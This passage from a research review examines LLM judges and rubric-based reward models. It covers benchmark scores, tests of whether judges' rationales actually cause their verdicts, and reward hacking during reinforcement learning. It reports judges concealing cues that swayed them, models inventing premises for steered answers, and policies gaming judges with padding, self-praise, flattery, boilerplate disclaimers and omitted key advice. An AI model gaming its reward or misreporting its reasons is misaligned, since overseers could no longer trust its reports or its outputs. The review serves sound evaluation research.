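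Removing the contribution reward nevertheless lowered the 32-billion-parameter system's accuracy from 80.8% to 76.1% on RM-Bench and from 75.7% to 72.1% on RMB. Accuracy on RM-Bench fell by 3.2 points when all the modules were trained only jointly, and by 6.5 points when they were allowed to write in different formats.

Jiao and colleagues found the opposite when they gave the first turn of Branch-and-Rethink an extra reward for how much it improved the outcome. Average accuracy fell by 5.4 points for the smaller judge and 4.3 for the larger one. The disagreement could come from how the outcome is scored. DeCoRL's reward model gives a graded score, which nearly always changes a little when a module is removed. Branch-and-Rethink's verdict is either right or wrong, and often stays the same with or without the first turn. Jiao and colleagues describe their extra reward as infrequent and erratic.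 Training threads on preference labels would run into the same problem, since removing one thread seldom changes which response wins.

DeCoRL's experiments don't establish that dividing the judgement improves accuracy, because they don't include a comparison with one undivided judge trained on the same data. Running the modules one after another left RM-Bench accuracy almost unchanged, at 80.5%, and raised the waiting time from 316 to 1,172 milliseconds. If later modules could read earlier results in that version, then isolating the modules hardly affected accuracy; otherwise, the test measures only speed.

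RM-R1 is a rough substitute, because some of its versions also start from Qwen instruction models. DeCoRL scored 1.7 points higher than RM-R1 on RM-Bench at 32 billion parameters and 1.5 points higher at 14 billion. However, *Beyond Length Scaling* lists the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 at 75.1%, 3.5 points above DeCoRL. The training data differ, so these comparisons are weak evidence about the modules themselves.

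### Comparing the published scores

Several of these papers claim the best results of their time. The table puts the scores side by side.

| Judge | Parameters (billions) | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM | 27 | 86.0 | 72.7 | 69.0 |
| RM-R1 (distilled version) | 32 | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 |
| Reward Reasoning Model | 32 | 91.2 | 84.0 | 70.0 |
| Branch-and-Rethink | 14 | 92.1 | 85.9 | 74.7 |
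| DeCoRL | 32 | – | 80.8 | 75.7 |
| Mix-GRM | 8 | 91.8 | 82.7 | – |

DeCoRL claims the best result on RM-Bench, but that claim doesn't hold for this list because its comparison leaves out the other trained reasoning judges. Mix-GRM's 80.1% on RMB covers only pairs of answers, while the other scores also include a harder format with several answers.

The base models and training data differ from row to row, so the order can't show which way of handling criteria is best. The same judge can also get different scores in different papers. *Reward Reasoning Model* lists the distilled 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 at 80.1% on RewardBench, and *Beyond Length Scaling* lists it at 83.5%. That gap is larger than most of the effects in the ablations, so comparisons within one study are much more informative than rankings across studies.

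General models now also outscore these judges. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Gemini 3 Flash scored 95.3% on RewardBench and 93.8% on RM-Bench, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 95.5% and 91.4%. A small trained judge can still make sense when a training run needs millions of judgements, because each judgement costs far less.

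## Whether the written reasons account for the score

Suppose the judge's accuracy thread gives summary B of the leaflet 3 out of 5 and states that B has the wrong dose. A developer who corrects the dose can expect a higher score only if the error lowered the original one. The judge might instead have marked B down for its chatty style and then written about the dose, which is a real error and a plausible reason for a low score. Rewarding a judge only for its verdict doesn't prevent this.

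### Four properties of a rationale

| Property | What it requires | How a rationale can have it without explaining the score |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | A reader finds the reasons convincing | The dose really is wrong, but the style lowered the score |
| Agreement with human reasons | Experts give the same reasons | The judge has learned what experts usually write |
| Agreement with the score | The reasons support the score | The judge settled on a 3 and then wrote reasons for a 3 |
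| Faithfulness | The reasons were what caused the score | – |

A judge's chain of thought comes before the score, so it can be part of the cause, while an explanation written after the score can at best report the cause accurately. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, requires faithful reasoning to be consistent with the answer and to influence what follows. Reasoning meets the second condition if the model's later reasoning or answer changes when researchers insert altered reasoning.

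Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) define the term differently in *Faithful or Fabricated?*. They start from the condition that, once the evidence is fixed, the explanation makes no difference to the decision. A rationale with no influence at all would satisfy this condition. They test whether irrelevant information changes the verdict or the explanation, which doesn't test the condition directly, and they describe passing as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation.

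*C2-Faith* (2026) tests how well judges spot unfaithful reasoning in the answers they grade, but a judge that does this well could still misreport its own reasons. The test takes verified chains of reasoning and either replaces a step with one that doesn't follow or deletes some steps. Judges were much worse at locating the bad step than at detecting that there was one, and they overrated chains with missing steps.

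### Where the link can break

Within a thread, the judge writes an assessment of the answer and then a score, which usually follows closely from the assessment. According to *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), when a judge reasons first, its reasoning already contains the choice, and the verdict only copies it. Agreement between the score and the rationale is therefore expected and reveals little about where the rationale came from.

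The first step is less secure. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) often predicted a model's final answer from its internal activations before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations toward another answer made the model change its answer. When steered to a wrong answer this way, the model sometimes invented false premises to support it and sometimes gave reasons that didn't lead to it. These were general models answering questions, but a judge could do the same. If the judge forms a poor impression of B while reading it for the accuracy thread, it may look for an accuracy problem to write about, and the rationale will then hide a halo effect.

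When a model call merges the threads, the total can also diverge from the written reasons, because the model may base it on a general impression. A fixed formula prevents this by computing the total from the thread scores, but each score may still not follow from its rationale. If style lowered B's accuracy score, that error carries into the total.

The choice of criteria can mislead even when every thread is faithful. Suppose a judge reads two summaries, A and B, leans towards B and then decides to assess completeness and clarity. The threads correctly give B 4 on both criteria and give A 2 on completeness and 3 on clarity, so B wins by 8 to 5. Each rationale accounts for its score, but none mentions that the judge left out accuracy, on which A leads. Writing the criteria before the judge sees the answers prevents its leaning from affecting which criteria are chosen.

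### Editing a rationale or a verdict

The most direct test of a rationale is to change it. The experimenter keeps the request $x$, the answer $y$ and the criterion $c$ the same, replaces the judge's rationale $z$ with an edited version $z'$, and has the judge continue from there to a score $s$. The effect of the edit is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[s \mid x,y,c,z'] - \mathbb{E}[s \mid x,y,c,z].$$

For the leaflet, $z'$ could say that B gives the correct dose. The experimenter should first cut any sentence that states the score, since the judge would copy it. A second edit that changes only the wording gives a baseline, because rewording alone can shift the score slightly.

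This test is hard to interpret for judges because the answer being scored stays in the context. A judge may check the edited claim against B, find that it is false and still give a 3. It would then look unfaithful because it corrected an error. Deleting the rationale has a similar problem, since the judge can work out the same score again from the answer. If the score does change, the cause might be the loss of useful information rather than the loss of the reasoning itself.

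*CRoS* (2026) describes what can happen when developers use such tests as training rewards. A model rewarded whenever cutting its reasoning changes its answer may learn to write less useful reasoning, since an answer close to a guess changes easily. A model rewarded for following mistakes inserted into its reasoning may learn to stop correcting itself. These tests are therefore safer as measurements than as training targets.

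*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that text inserted into models' reasoning affected their outputs without the models acknowledging it. The researchers inserted a reason for leaving out something that the model would normally mention, then asked the model why it had left it out. They sorted the replies into those that disclosed the inserted reason, those that made up another and those that evaded the question. A developer who wants to know why a thread gave a 3 should therefore read its original chain of thought instead of asking for an explanation later.

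The closest experiment on judges is in *Judging in Latent Space* (2026), whose judge reasons in a sequence of internal vectors instead of text. The researchers edited a criterion to favour a chosen answer, and compared this with an edit that changed only the wording. On 398 pairs, changing the criterion shifted the judge's preference by an average of 4.58 in log-odds, enough to move a 50% preference to about 99%. When they gave the judge the original criterion with the reasoning it had produced under the edited one, its preference still shifted by 2.75, enough to move 50% to 94%. The reasoning evidently accounted for much of the effect. Researchers could run the same test on written threads by pasting a rationale from one version of a criterion into a prompt that contains another version.

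Flipping one thread's verdict would test whether a merging call relies on the threads' scores, though researchers don't appear to have published such a test. In the leaflet example, swapping the two accuracy scores gives A 3, 2 and 3 and gives B 5, 4 and 4. B now leads on every criterion, so it should win whatever the weights. If the merging call still picks A, it must be relying on something other than the scores. It may, for good reason, be rejecting the swapped scores after rereading the leaflets and finding them wrong. Running the test with and without the leaflets in the prompt would help show whether this is why it picks A.

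Researchers can also edit a judge's internal activations. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) did this layer by layer in 41 judges. Edits first changed the verdict at a median of 58% of the way through the layers, an earlier layer than the first one where the researchers could read the verdict from the activations. Such tests can show where a verdict takes shape, but they don't translate the activations into a reason such as "the dose is wrong".

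### Adding an irrelevant cue

A simpler test adds information that shouldn't affect the verdict, then checks whether the verdict changes and whether the rationale mentions the added information. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran this test on six judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. They took 100 pairs of answers to factual questions (ELI5) and 100 pairs of stories (LitBench), added an invented label to each text, such as a writing date of 2025 or 1950, and then swapped the labels.

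In the table, the shift is the change in how often the judge chose the first text, in percentage points. Mentions are the percentage of rationales that refer to the label.

| Label | Judge | Shift, ELI5 | Mentions, ELI5 | Shift, LitBench | Mentions, LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 1950 | GPT-4o | 30 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 2025 or 1950 | Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| 2025 or 1950 | Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46 | 31 | 0 |
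| 2025 or 1950 | Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57 | 29 | 5 |
| Black or white author | Qwen3-235B | −3 | 46 | 5 | 4 |

The judges often favoured the text labelled as newer without mentioning the label in their rationales. Telling Qwen3-235B which story had an educated author moved its choices by 74 points, the largest shift in the study, and 13% of its rationales mentioned the author's education. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier test of the same kind, the rationales never mentioned the labels.

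The last row of the table shows the opposite mismatch. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in almost half its rationales on factual questions, yet the label had no clear effect on its choices. The measured shift in choices is a net figure, so flips in opposite directions could cancel out, but the result is still a good reason not to treat a mention as proof of influence.

The judges gave the chosen text first and a brief reason second, as the prompt required, so they were probably explaining choices they had already made. The results therefore apply to explanations written after the verdict and don't show whether the judges would have reported the label in a chain of thought written before it. The judges are also fairly old models.

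A rationale can be partly faithful even if it omits a cue that influenced the verdict. For example, a label might lead a judge to read one answer more critically and find a real error that then decides the verdict. A rationale that cited only the error would be incomplete, but the error would still have mattered. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming a hint. The paper also shows that it is hard to detect automatically when reasoning acknowledges a hint's influence. Human annotators agreed with only 36% of the acknowledgments gpt-oss-20b flagged, and with 80% of those GPT-4o flagged.

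Tapwal and colleagues used cues to compare ways of organising the judgement, which is more directly relevant to separate threads. Five judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared summaries, mostly pairs of paraphrases with the same content. Under one prompt, the judge gave an overall verdict with an explanation. A second prompt listed four criteria. Under a third, the judge wrote notes on each criterion with supporting quotations, then scored the summaries using only those notes, which it couldn't change. The researchers padded one summary with redundant text and measured how far verdicts moved towards that summary.

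| Prompt | Shift towards the padded summary (points) | Explanations that echo the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 4–11 | 30–55% |
| Four criteria named | 9–14 | 48–70% |
| Notes on each criterion first | 0–2 | 15–26% |

Naming the criteria made the judges easier to sway, but writing the notes first nearly removed the effect. Rewriting one summary in a more confident tone put the prompts in the same order. When the researchers told judges that two labels had been swapped, 75 to 85% of verdicts changed under the first two prompts and 5 to 22% under the third.

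However, the difference may come from when the judge writes its reasons. The paper describes the second method as reasoning through the criteria before deciding, but its printed prompt lists the verdict before a two-to-four-sentence explanation. If the judge followed that order, only the third method put the evidence first. The third method also kept all four criteria together, so the experiment supports collecting evidence before scoring but doesn't test judging each criterion separately. The figures have no confidence intervals, and the third method produced more ties. Ties are usually correct for paraphrases but could be a drawback when one summary is slightly better.

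### Predicting verdicts from criterion scores

Some judges score each criterion and then give an overall verdict of their own. For these, a regression can show how closely the two are connected. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, applied one to Arena-Hard Auto, an automatic benchmark that compares models' answers with those of a baseline model. The judges rated each pair of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict, all in one call. With $f_{ij}$ for the rating of pair $i$ on criterion $j$ and $o_i$ for the overall verdict, the basic model is

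$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5}\beta_j f_{ij} + \epsilon_i.$$

The coefficients $\beta_j$ are the weights the judge appears to use, and $\epsilon_i$ is the part of the verdict that the ratings don't explain. A second model adds squares and products of the ratings to allow for interactions, such as style counting only when an answer is correct. The table gives the share of variance in the overall verdicts that the second model explains.

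| Judge | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.4% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 48.1% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 39.4–40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 9.5–12.6% |

The interactions added only 2 to 4 points, so a complicated way of combining the ratings doesn't seem to be the explanation. Taken at face value, the ratings account for about three quarters of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts but very little in DeepSeek's.

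Part of the unexplained share may come from the instructions, which told judges to decide for each task how much every criterion should count. A single regression over all tasks assumes fixed weights. Suppose a judge uses only its accuracy rating on half the tasks and only its clarity rating on the other half. If the two ratings have equal variance and correlation $r$, the regression explains $(1+r)/2$ of the variance in the verdicts, although the ratings determine every verdict. That is 50% if the ratings are uncorrelated and 96.5% if their correlation is 0.93. Feuer and colleagues report correlations above 0.93 for most criteria. If the correlations are that high for individual verdicts, changing weights can't explain much of the unexplained share.

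Unreadable replies could matter more, because Feuer and colleagues counted a rating they couldn't extract as no preference, which weakens any link between ratings and verdicts. This affected about 8 to 40% of DeepSeek's ratings, depending on the setting, so its low figures may reflect formatting more than judgement. QwQ-32B's rate never exceeded about 5%, yet its ratings left half or more of the variation in its verdicts unexplained. This is better evidence that a judge can write down ratings and then decide on some other basis.

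A high share wouldn't establish faithfulness, because a judge that forms one general impression and copies it into all five ratings and the verdict would reach 100%. Threads whose scores a program adds up would also reach 100%, because the formula guarantees the connection. The regression is most useful for checking a merging call.

In another test, judges rated some criteria in isolation. The models' absolute scores changed a lot, but their ranking stayed largely the same.

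### Agreement with experts' reasons

In the Qwen team's study, Wang and colleagues introduced rationale consistency, the share of experts' reasons that a judge also gives. They sampled HelpSteer3, a set of expert preferences with written reasons, taking 250 examples each from general conversation, code, science and multilingual requests. They used GPT-5 to split each expert's explanation into separate points, dropping general remarks and repetition, and kept examples with three to seven points. They then asked 19 models for a verdict and five reasons for each example.

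Another model compares each human reason $i$ with each of the judge's reasons $j$ and gives the match a score $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. A matching $\pi$ pairs them up so that no reason appears twice, and the metric uses the best one:

$$S = \max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij}, \qquad RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(k)}}{|R_h^{(k)}|}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples and $|R_h^{(k)}|$ is the number of human reasons in example $k$. Suppose an expert rejects summary B because it gives the wrong dose, calls alcohol safe and recommends the wrong storage temperature. If the judge's only reason is that B is wrong about the dose and alcohol, the judge gets credit for only one of the three points and scores 0.33. This keeps a judge from getting credit for every human reason with one broad statement.

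The best models scored only about 0.4. The limit of five reasons lowers the highest possible score somewhat, since a judge can recover at most five of seven points, and a second expert wouldn't list exactly the same reasons as the first. The differences between models are more informative. OpenAI's o3-mini scored almost 50% below o3, although their verdicts were about equally accurate, and Gemini 3 Flash scored well below Gemini 3 Pro. Matching the reasons with DeepSeek-R1 instead of a Qwen model barely changed the scores. The ranking was also similar on 207 creative-writing examples from other annotators, with a correlation of 0.85.

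Wang and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to describe a judge reaching the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. The study contains no evidence that o3-mini has such a goal.

The researchers then used experts' reasons to train judges with GRPO. The rationale reward depends on how many of the expert's reasons the judge recovers and how early in its list they appear:

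$$R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_{k} P@k\;\mathbb{1}(k), \qquad R = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}.$$

$\mathbb{1}(k)$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches one of the expert's, and $P@k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match. If the expert gave three reasons and the judge's first and third match, the rationale reward is $(1 + 2/3)/3 = 0.56$. If its third and fourth match instead, the reward is 0.28. The outcome reward is 1 or 0 for the verdict, so a wrong verdict gets no reward however good the reasons are. Extra reasons at the end of the list don't lower the reward, and training did not limit the number of reasons, so the reward may encourage long lists.

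The table compares this reward with one for the verdict alone. The benchmark scores are for the larger of two judges, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Training reward | Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | Rationale consistency, creative writing | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.1% | 23.9% | – | – |
| Verdict only | 21.1% | 16.8% | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Rationale × verdict | 37.2% | 25.3% | 87.1% | 82.0% |

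Rewarding only the verdict moved the judge's reasons further from the experts', while the combined reward brought them closer. Most of that improvement was on the kind of data used in training, and on creative writing the judge finished only 1.4 points above where it started. On JudgeBench, the smaller judge (14 billion parameters) gained more than the larger one, rising from 70.0% to 79.1%.

The judge that gave better reasons also produced a better policy. Wang and colleagues used the two versions of the larger judge as reward models to train a policy, then tested the results on the difficult requests and creative-writing tasks in Arena Hard v2. On the difficult requests, the policy scored 12.6% before this training, 19.1% after training with the verdict-only judge and 21.2% with the judge trained on the combined reward. The confidence intervals of the last two scores overlap. On creative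 writing, the scores were 41.1%, 62.0% and 69.1%, and the 7-point difference between the two judges is too large to attribute to the uncertainty in the scores. The combined reward used more information from the experts about every pair, so richer labels may explain the gains, whether or not the reasons caused the verdicts.

Rationale consistency can't show whether a judge's written reasons account for its verdict. A judge that picks the longer answer and says so would score close to 0 even though its reasons are faithful, while one that picks the longer answer and then lists what an expert would probably say could score highly. Multiplying the reward for the reasons by the reward for the verdict doesn't exclude the second case, because a judge can earn both without basing its verdict on its reasons. When the researchers rewarded the reasons alone, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted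 its reasoning, so a model can evidently learn to write good reasons without letting them decide the verdict.

One result in the study suggests that judges fit reasons to verdicts they have already chosen. DeepSeek-R1 labelled flaws in the individual reasons, and the share that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% under the verdict-only reward. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge often picks a winner first and then praises it. That is reasonable, but the increase may also have occurred because one-sided praise is shorter and easier to write than a comparison. The combined reward reduced the share to 0.05%, but that reward is higher for reasons in the experts' comparative style, so the judge might have changed how it writes rather than how it decides.

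*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* likewise rejects the assumption that rewarding correct outcomes teaches a generative reward model sound causal reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) extends the argument to language models in general. It measures the causal importance of reasoning separately from features such as explicit calculations and concrete steps, which make reasoning look thorough even when the answer doesn't depend on it.

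### Explanations that predict behaviour

Written reasoning made many of the judges in earlier sections more accurate, but that doesn't show that it reflects how they reached their scores, because the extra text also gives a model more computation before it answers. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026), a review, concludes that written reasoning often helps but is often an imperfect report of the underlying process. It favors the hypothesis that reasoning takes place mainly in the model's internal states, but presents this as a starting point for research and allows that the answer may vary by task.

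An imperfect report can still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a similar question. A model might judge that a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will decide about a patient who differs in one or two details, once without the explanation and once with it. If the predictor's accuracy is $a_0$ without the explanation and $a_1$ with it, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

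$$NSG = \frac{a_1-a_0}{1-a_0}.$$

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, income, employment, marketing and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 0.11 to 0.37. An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% scores 0.3. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they used the models' chains of thought instead of their explanations.

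This test has an advantage over tests that use irrelevant cues, because relevant changes should always affect some answers. Irrelevant cues affect newer models less often, and when a judge ignores a label, the result doesn't show whether the judge would have reported using it.

Most of the explanations' predictive value, however, comes from sensible reasons that another model could also have given. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the score fell only from 30.2% to 28.0% for the Claude models and from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models. A model's own explanations kept an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points in all five model families, which suggests that models have some information about their own decisions.

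Between 5 and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and gave as its reason a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Scores ranged from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. Judging which of two answers is better may be closer to the dilemmas, since both involve weighing values, but Mayne and colleagues didn't test that.

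Their method would suit separate threads well. An evaluator could correct only the dose in summary B, then have a predictor estimate the new accuracy, completeness and clarity scores, with and without the original rationales. If the accuracy rationale cited the dose as an error, the predictor should predict a higher accuracy score and the same clarity score. Running the threads again would show whether the predictions were right, and the evaluator should first examine any thread whose score changed for no reason given in its rationale.

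## Training a model against criterion-by-criterion rewards

A test set for judges contains answers collected beforehand, but in training the policy keeps writing new ones, and the algorithm reinforces whichever ones the judge scores highly, even by mistake. Suppose accuracy alone determines the reward, and the accuracy thread wrongly passes 5% of leaflet summaries that give the wrong dose. If the policy writes 16 such summaries, there is a 56% chance that at least one passes. If exactly one does, its advantage under GRPO is 3.87, which strongly reinforces whatever caused the error. The policy then writes more summaries of that kind, so the thread makes more mistakes even though it hasn't changed. Pan and colleagues describe a similar problem in learned reward models. As training proceeds, the policy's text becomes less like the reward model's training data, and the reward model has to extrapolate.

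Researchers call this reward hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, present a test environment called CHERRL and write the judge's score as

$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases and $\epsilon$ is noise. Reward hacking occurs when the average of $B$ rises during training while real quality stays level or falls. A test set can show how large $B$ is for the answers it contains, but not how large it becomes once training rewards the policy for raising it. Agreement among judges has the same limit. The three judges used by Malaquias Junior and colleagues gave 16 models identical ranks, but nobody had trained those models against the criteria.

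### How a policy can exploit criteria

A policy can satisfy the wording of a criterion without doing what the criterion's author wanted. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that rewards advising the user to consult a healthcare provider, which a policy can pass by adding the same disclaimer to every answer.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge passed a criterion that three stronger judges all rejected. In 36.0% of them, the criterion required several things and the answer contained only some. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer never stated. In the other 29.4%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. The proportions were almost the same for a weak and a strong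 training judge. Splitting compound criteria should reduce the first kind of mistake, but a judge can still make the other two on a narrow criterion.

A policy can also leave out something important and make up the lost points on other criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a small test for this that can be run before training. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how each edit changed a weighted sum of criteria. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about the effect of a harmless rewording. An answer that dropped the key recommendation and named one more relevant item would therefore score higher than the original.

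With separate threads, the easiest way to raise the total reward may be through the most lenient thread. Giving that thread a small weight only partly prevents this, because GRPO compares answers to the same request. If all 16 leaflet summaries fail on accuracy and pass on completeness, the clarity scores alone determine which ones training reinforces, however small their weight. If the clarity thread gives higher scores to summaries with many headings, it will do so even when the dose is wrong, because it doesn't receive the accuracy verdict. If the threads share a weakness, a single trick can raise several scores.

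### The case for many narrow checks

A poor answer is less likely to pass many independent checks by accident than to pass one. Suppose a holistic judge wrongly gives a poor answer full marks 10% of the time and zero otherwise. Ten narrow checks that each wrongly pass it 10% of the time, independently, would give it full marks once in ten billion times. The poor answer's average reward is the same either way, but the ten checks usually give it no more than two points out of ten, which makes a good answer easier to distinguish reliably.

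This argument applies to accidental errors, but training makes the errors systematic. If the reward is the sum of the check scores, the policy can learn to exploit the checks one at a time, because each success adds a little reward. Requiring every check to pass removes those intermediate rewards, but it also rejects many good answers if the verdicts are noisy.

Narrow checks also make failures easier to locate. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the criteria for 500 prompts by what the judge had to look for. Criteria met by including something in the answer carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that required checking correctness or the absence of something carried 8.6%. During training, the pass rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on the second. A single overall score would have hidden this difference. But a developer still needs another judge to interpret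 the verdicts, since a pass rate can also rise because the policy has learned to pass the checks without improving.

### Checklist feedback against reward models

OpenAI introduced rule-based rewards for safety in 2024. Chen and colleagues group them with later checklist methods because both break quality into yes/no propositions. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) also uses rubric scores as rewards. In the CHERRL paper, Wang and colleagues cite it among projects that reported models exploiting the judge with tactics that included padding, self-praise and flattery.

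Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared checklist feedback with ordinary reward models in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They built checklists for 130,000 user instructions by having Qwen2.5-72B read answers of varying quality and list ways an answer could fail. The same model then scored each answer on each item separately, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 sampled scores per item. Where a program could check an item exactly, they averaged the program's result with the model's score. They then used a weighted mean of the item scores to decide which of two answers was better.

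The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these preferences with direct preference optimisation, which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs. IFEval tests instructions that a program can check. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the model followed them, under a lenient and a strict reading. InFoBench breaks each instruction into requirements and measures how many the answer meets.

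| Source of the preferences | IFEval, lenient | IFEval, strict | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 75.0 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 75.8 | 68.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 73.8 | 70.2 | 83.5 |
| Qwen judge, four general qualities | 71.5 | 69.1 | 80.0 |
| Qwen judge, no checklist | 73.0 | 68.9 | 76.1 |
| Qwen judge with checklist | 77.3 | 72.6 | 84.1 |

Checklist feedback was the only method that improved the model on all five benchmarks in the study, although its gain on IFEval under strict scoring was negligible. Training with Skywork gave much better results on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests. A reward model's benchmark rank can be a poor guide to its value in training. Skywork ranked 4th on RewardBench at the time and ArmoRM 24th, yet ArmoRM produced the better policy on InFoBench and strict IFEval.

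The comparison with the same judge and no checklist is the closest to a test of decomposition, because the judge model, the training method and most of the prompt stay the same. The checklist version scores 8.0 points higher on InFoBench. But it also adds the programs, chooses training pairs by a different rule, and uses 25 samples for every checklist item instead of 25 for the whole answer. Viswanathan and colleagues report that using fewer samples reduced accuracy only modestly, so the extra samples alone probably don't explain the gain. InFoBench may also favour checklist training because it scores answers in much the same way.

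The judge with four general qualities also scored each one separately, but it did 4.1 points worse on InFoBench than the judge with checklists. This suggests that writing criteria for each instruction matters more than scoring them separately, although the two judges also used different scales and numbers of samples.

The study gives the model little opportunity to exploit the judge's errors, because the answer pairs come from the starting model and stay fixed. Still, in early experiments the trained models sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. In response, Viswanathan and colleagues gave every checklist a maximum-weight criterion that requires a direct answer without irrelevant material.

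### How far the reward drifts from other judges

In 2026, several groups measured what happens when a policy trains on its own new answers for hundreds of steps. The studies by Mahmoud and colleagues and Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* all had the judge grade every criterion in one call. Their results therefore apply to rewards built from criteria, but may not carry over to separate threads. None of them had people rate the answers during training, and all used a stronger or different model as the reference.

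Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, changing only the subject and the training judge. Every 25 steps, they calculated the importance-weighted share of the policy's newly passed criteria that all three reference judges rejected. The table compares this share with how often each training judge agreed with the majority of the reference judges on the untrained model's answers.

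| Subject | Training judge | Agreement before training | New passes that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, about two thirds of the medical policy's new passes were false, up from 39% initially, despite an agreement rate of 82.9%. Some of the initial 39% may be noise, since a judge whose verdict varies between checks also creates new passes. The rise is harder to explain as noise, and it also occurred with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

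The stronger judge didn't make up for what the criteria left out. With the rubric, the reference judges preferred the final medical policy to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a 7-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

Yang and colleagues tracked the decline during training. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and every 20 steps both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the policy on a separate benchmark. In medicine, both scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In science, Claude's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak. A constant difference in strictness between the judges can't explain why one score fell while the other rose, but Claude's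 errors might have changed as the answers did.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares two sets of medical criteria from HealthBench. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each case, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physicians' criteria that the researchers kept out of training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. The same kind of training raised appropriateness in writing tasks by 16.0 points, so the effect depends on the task and its criteria.

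CHERRL gives clearer evidence about the cause because the researchers introduce the bias themselves. One judge scores the answer, and a second adds 0.5 if the answer contains a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight settings. On an instruction-following benchmark, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 31.7 to 33.3 after training without the bonus, but fell to 23.7 after training with a bonus for self-praise. On Arena-Hard, however, the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored higher than the one trained without it, 10.5 to 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge may reward the same features. A held-out judge therefore helps only if it doesn't share the training judge's bias.

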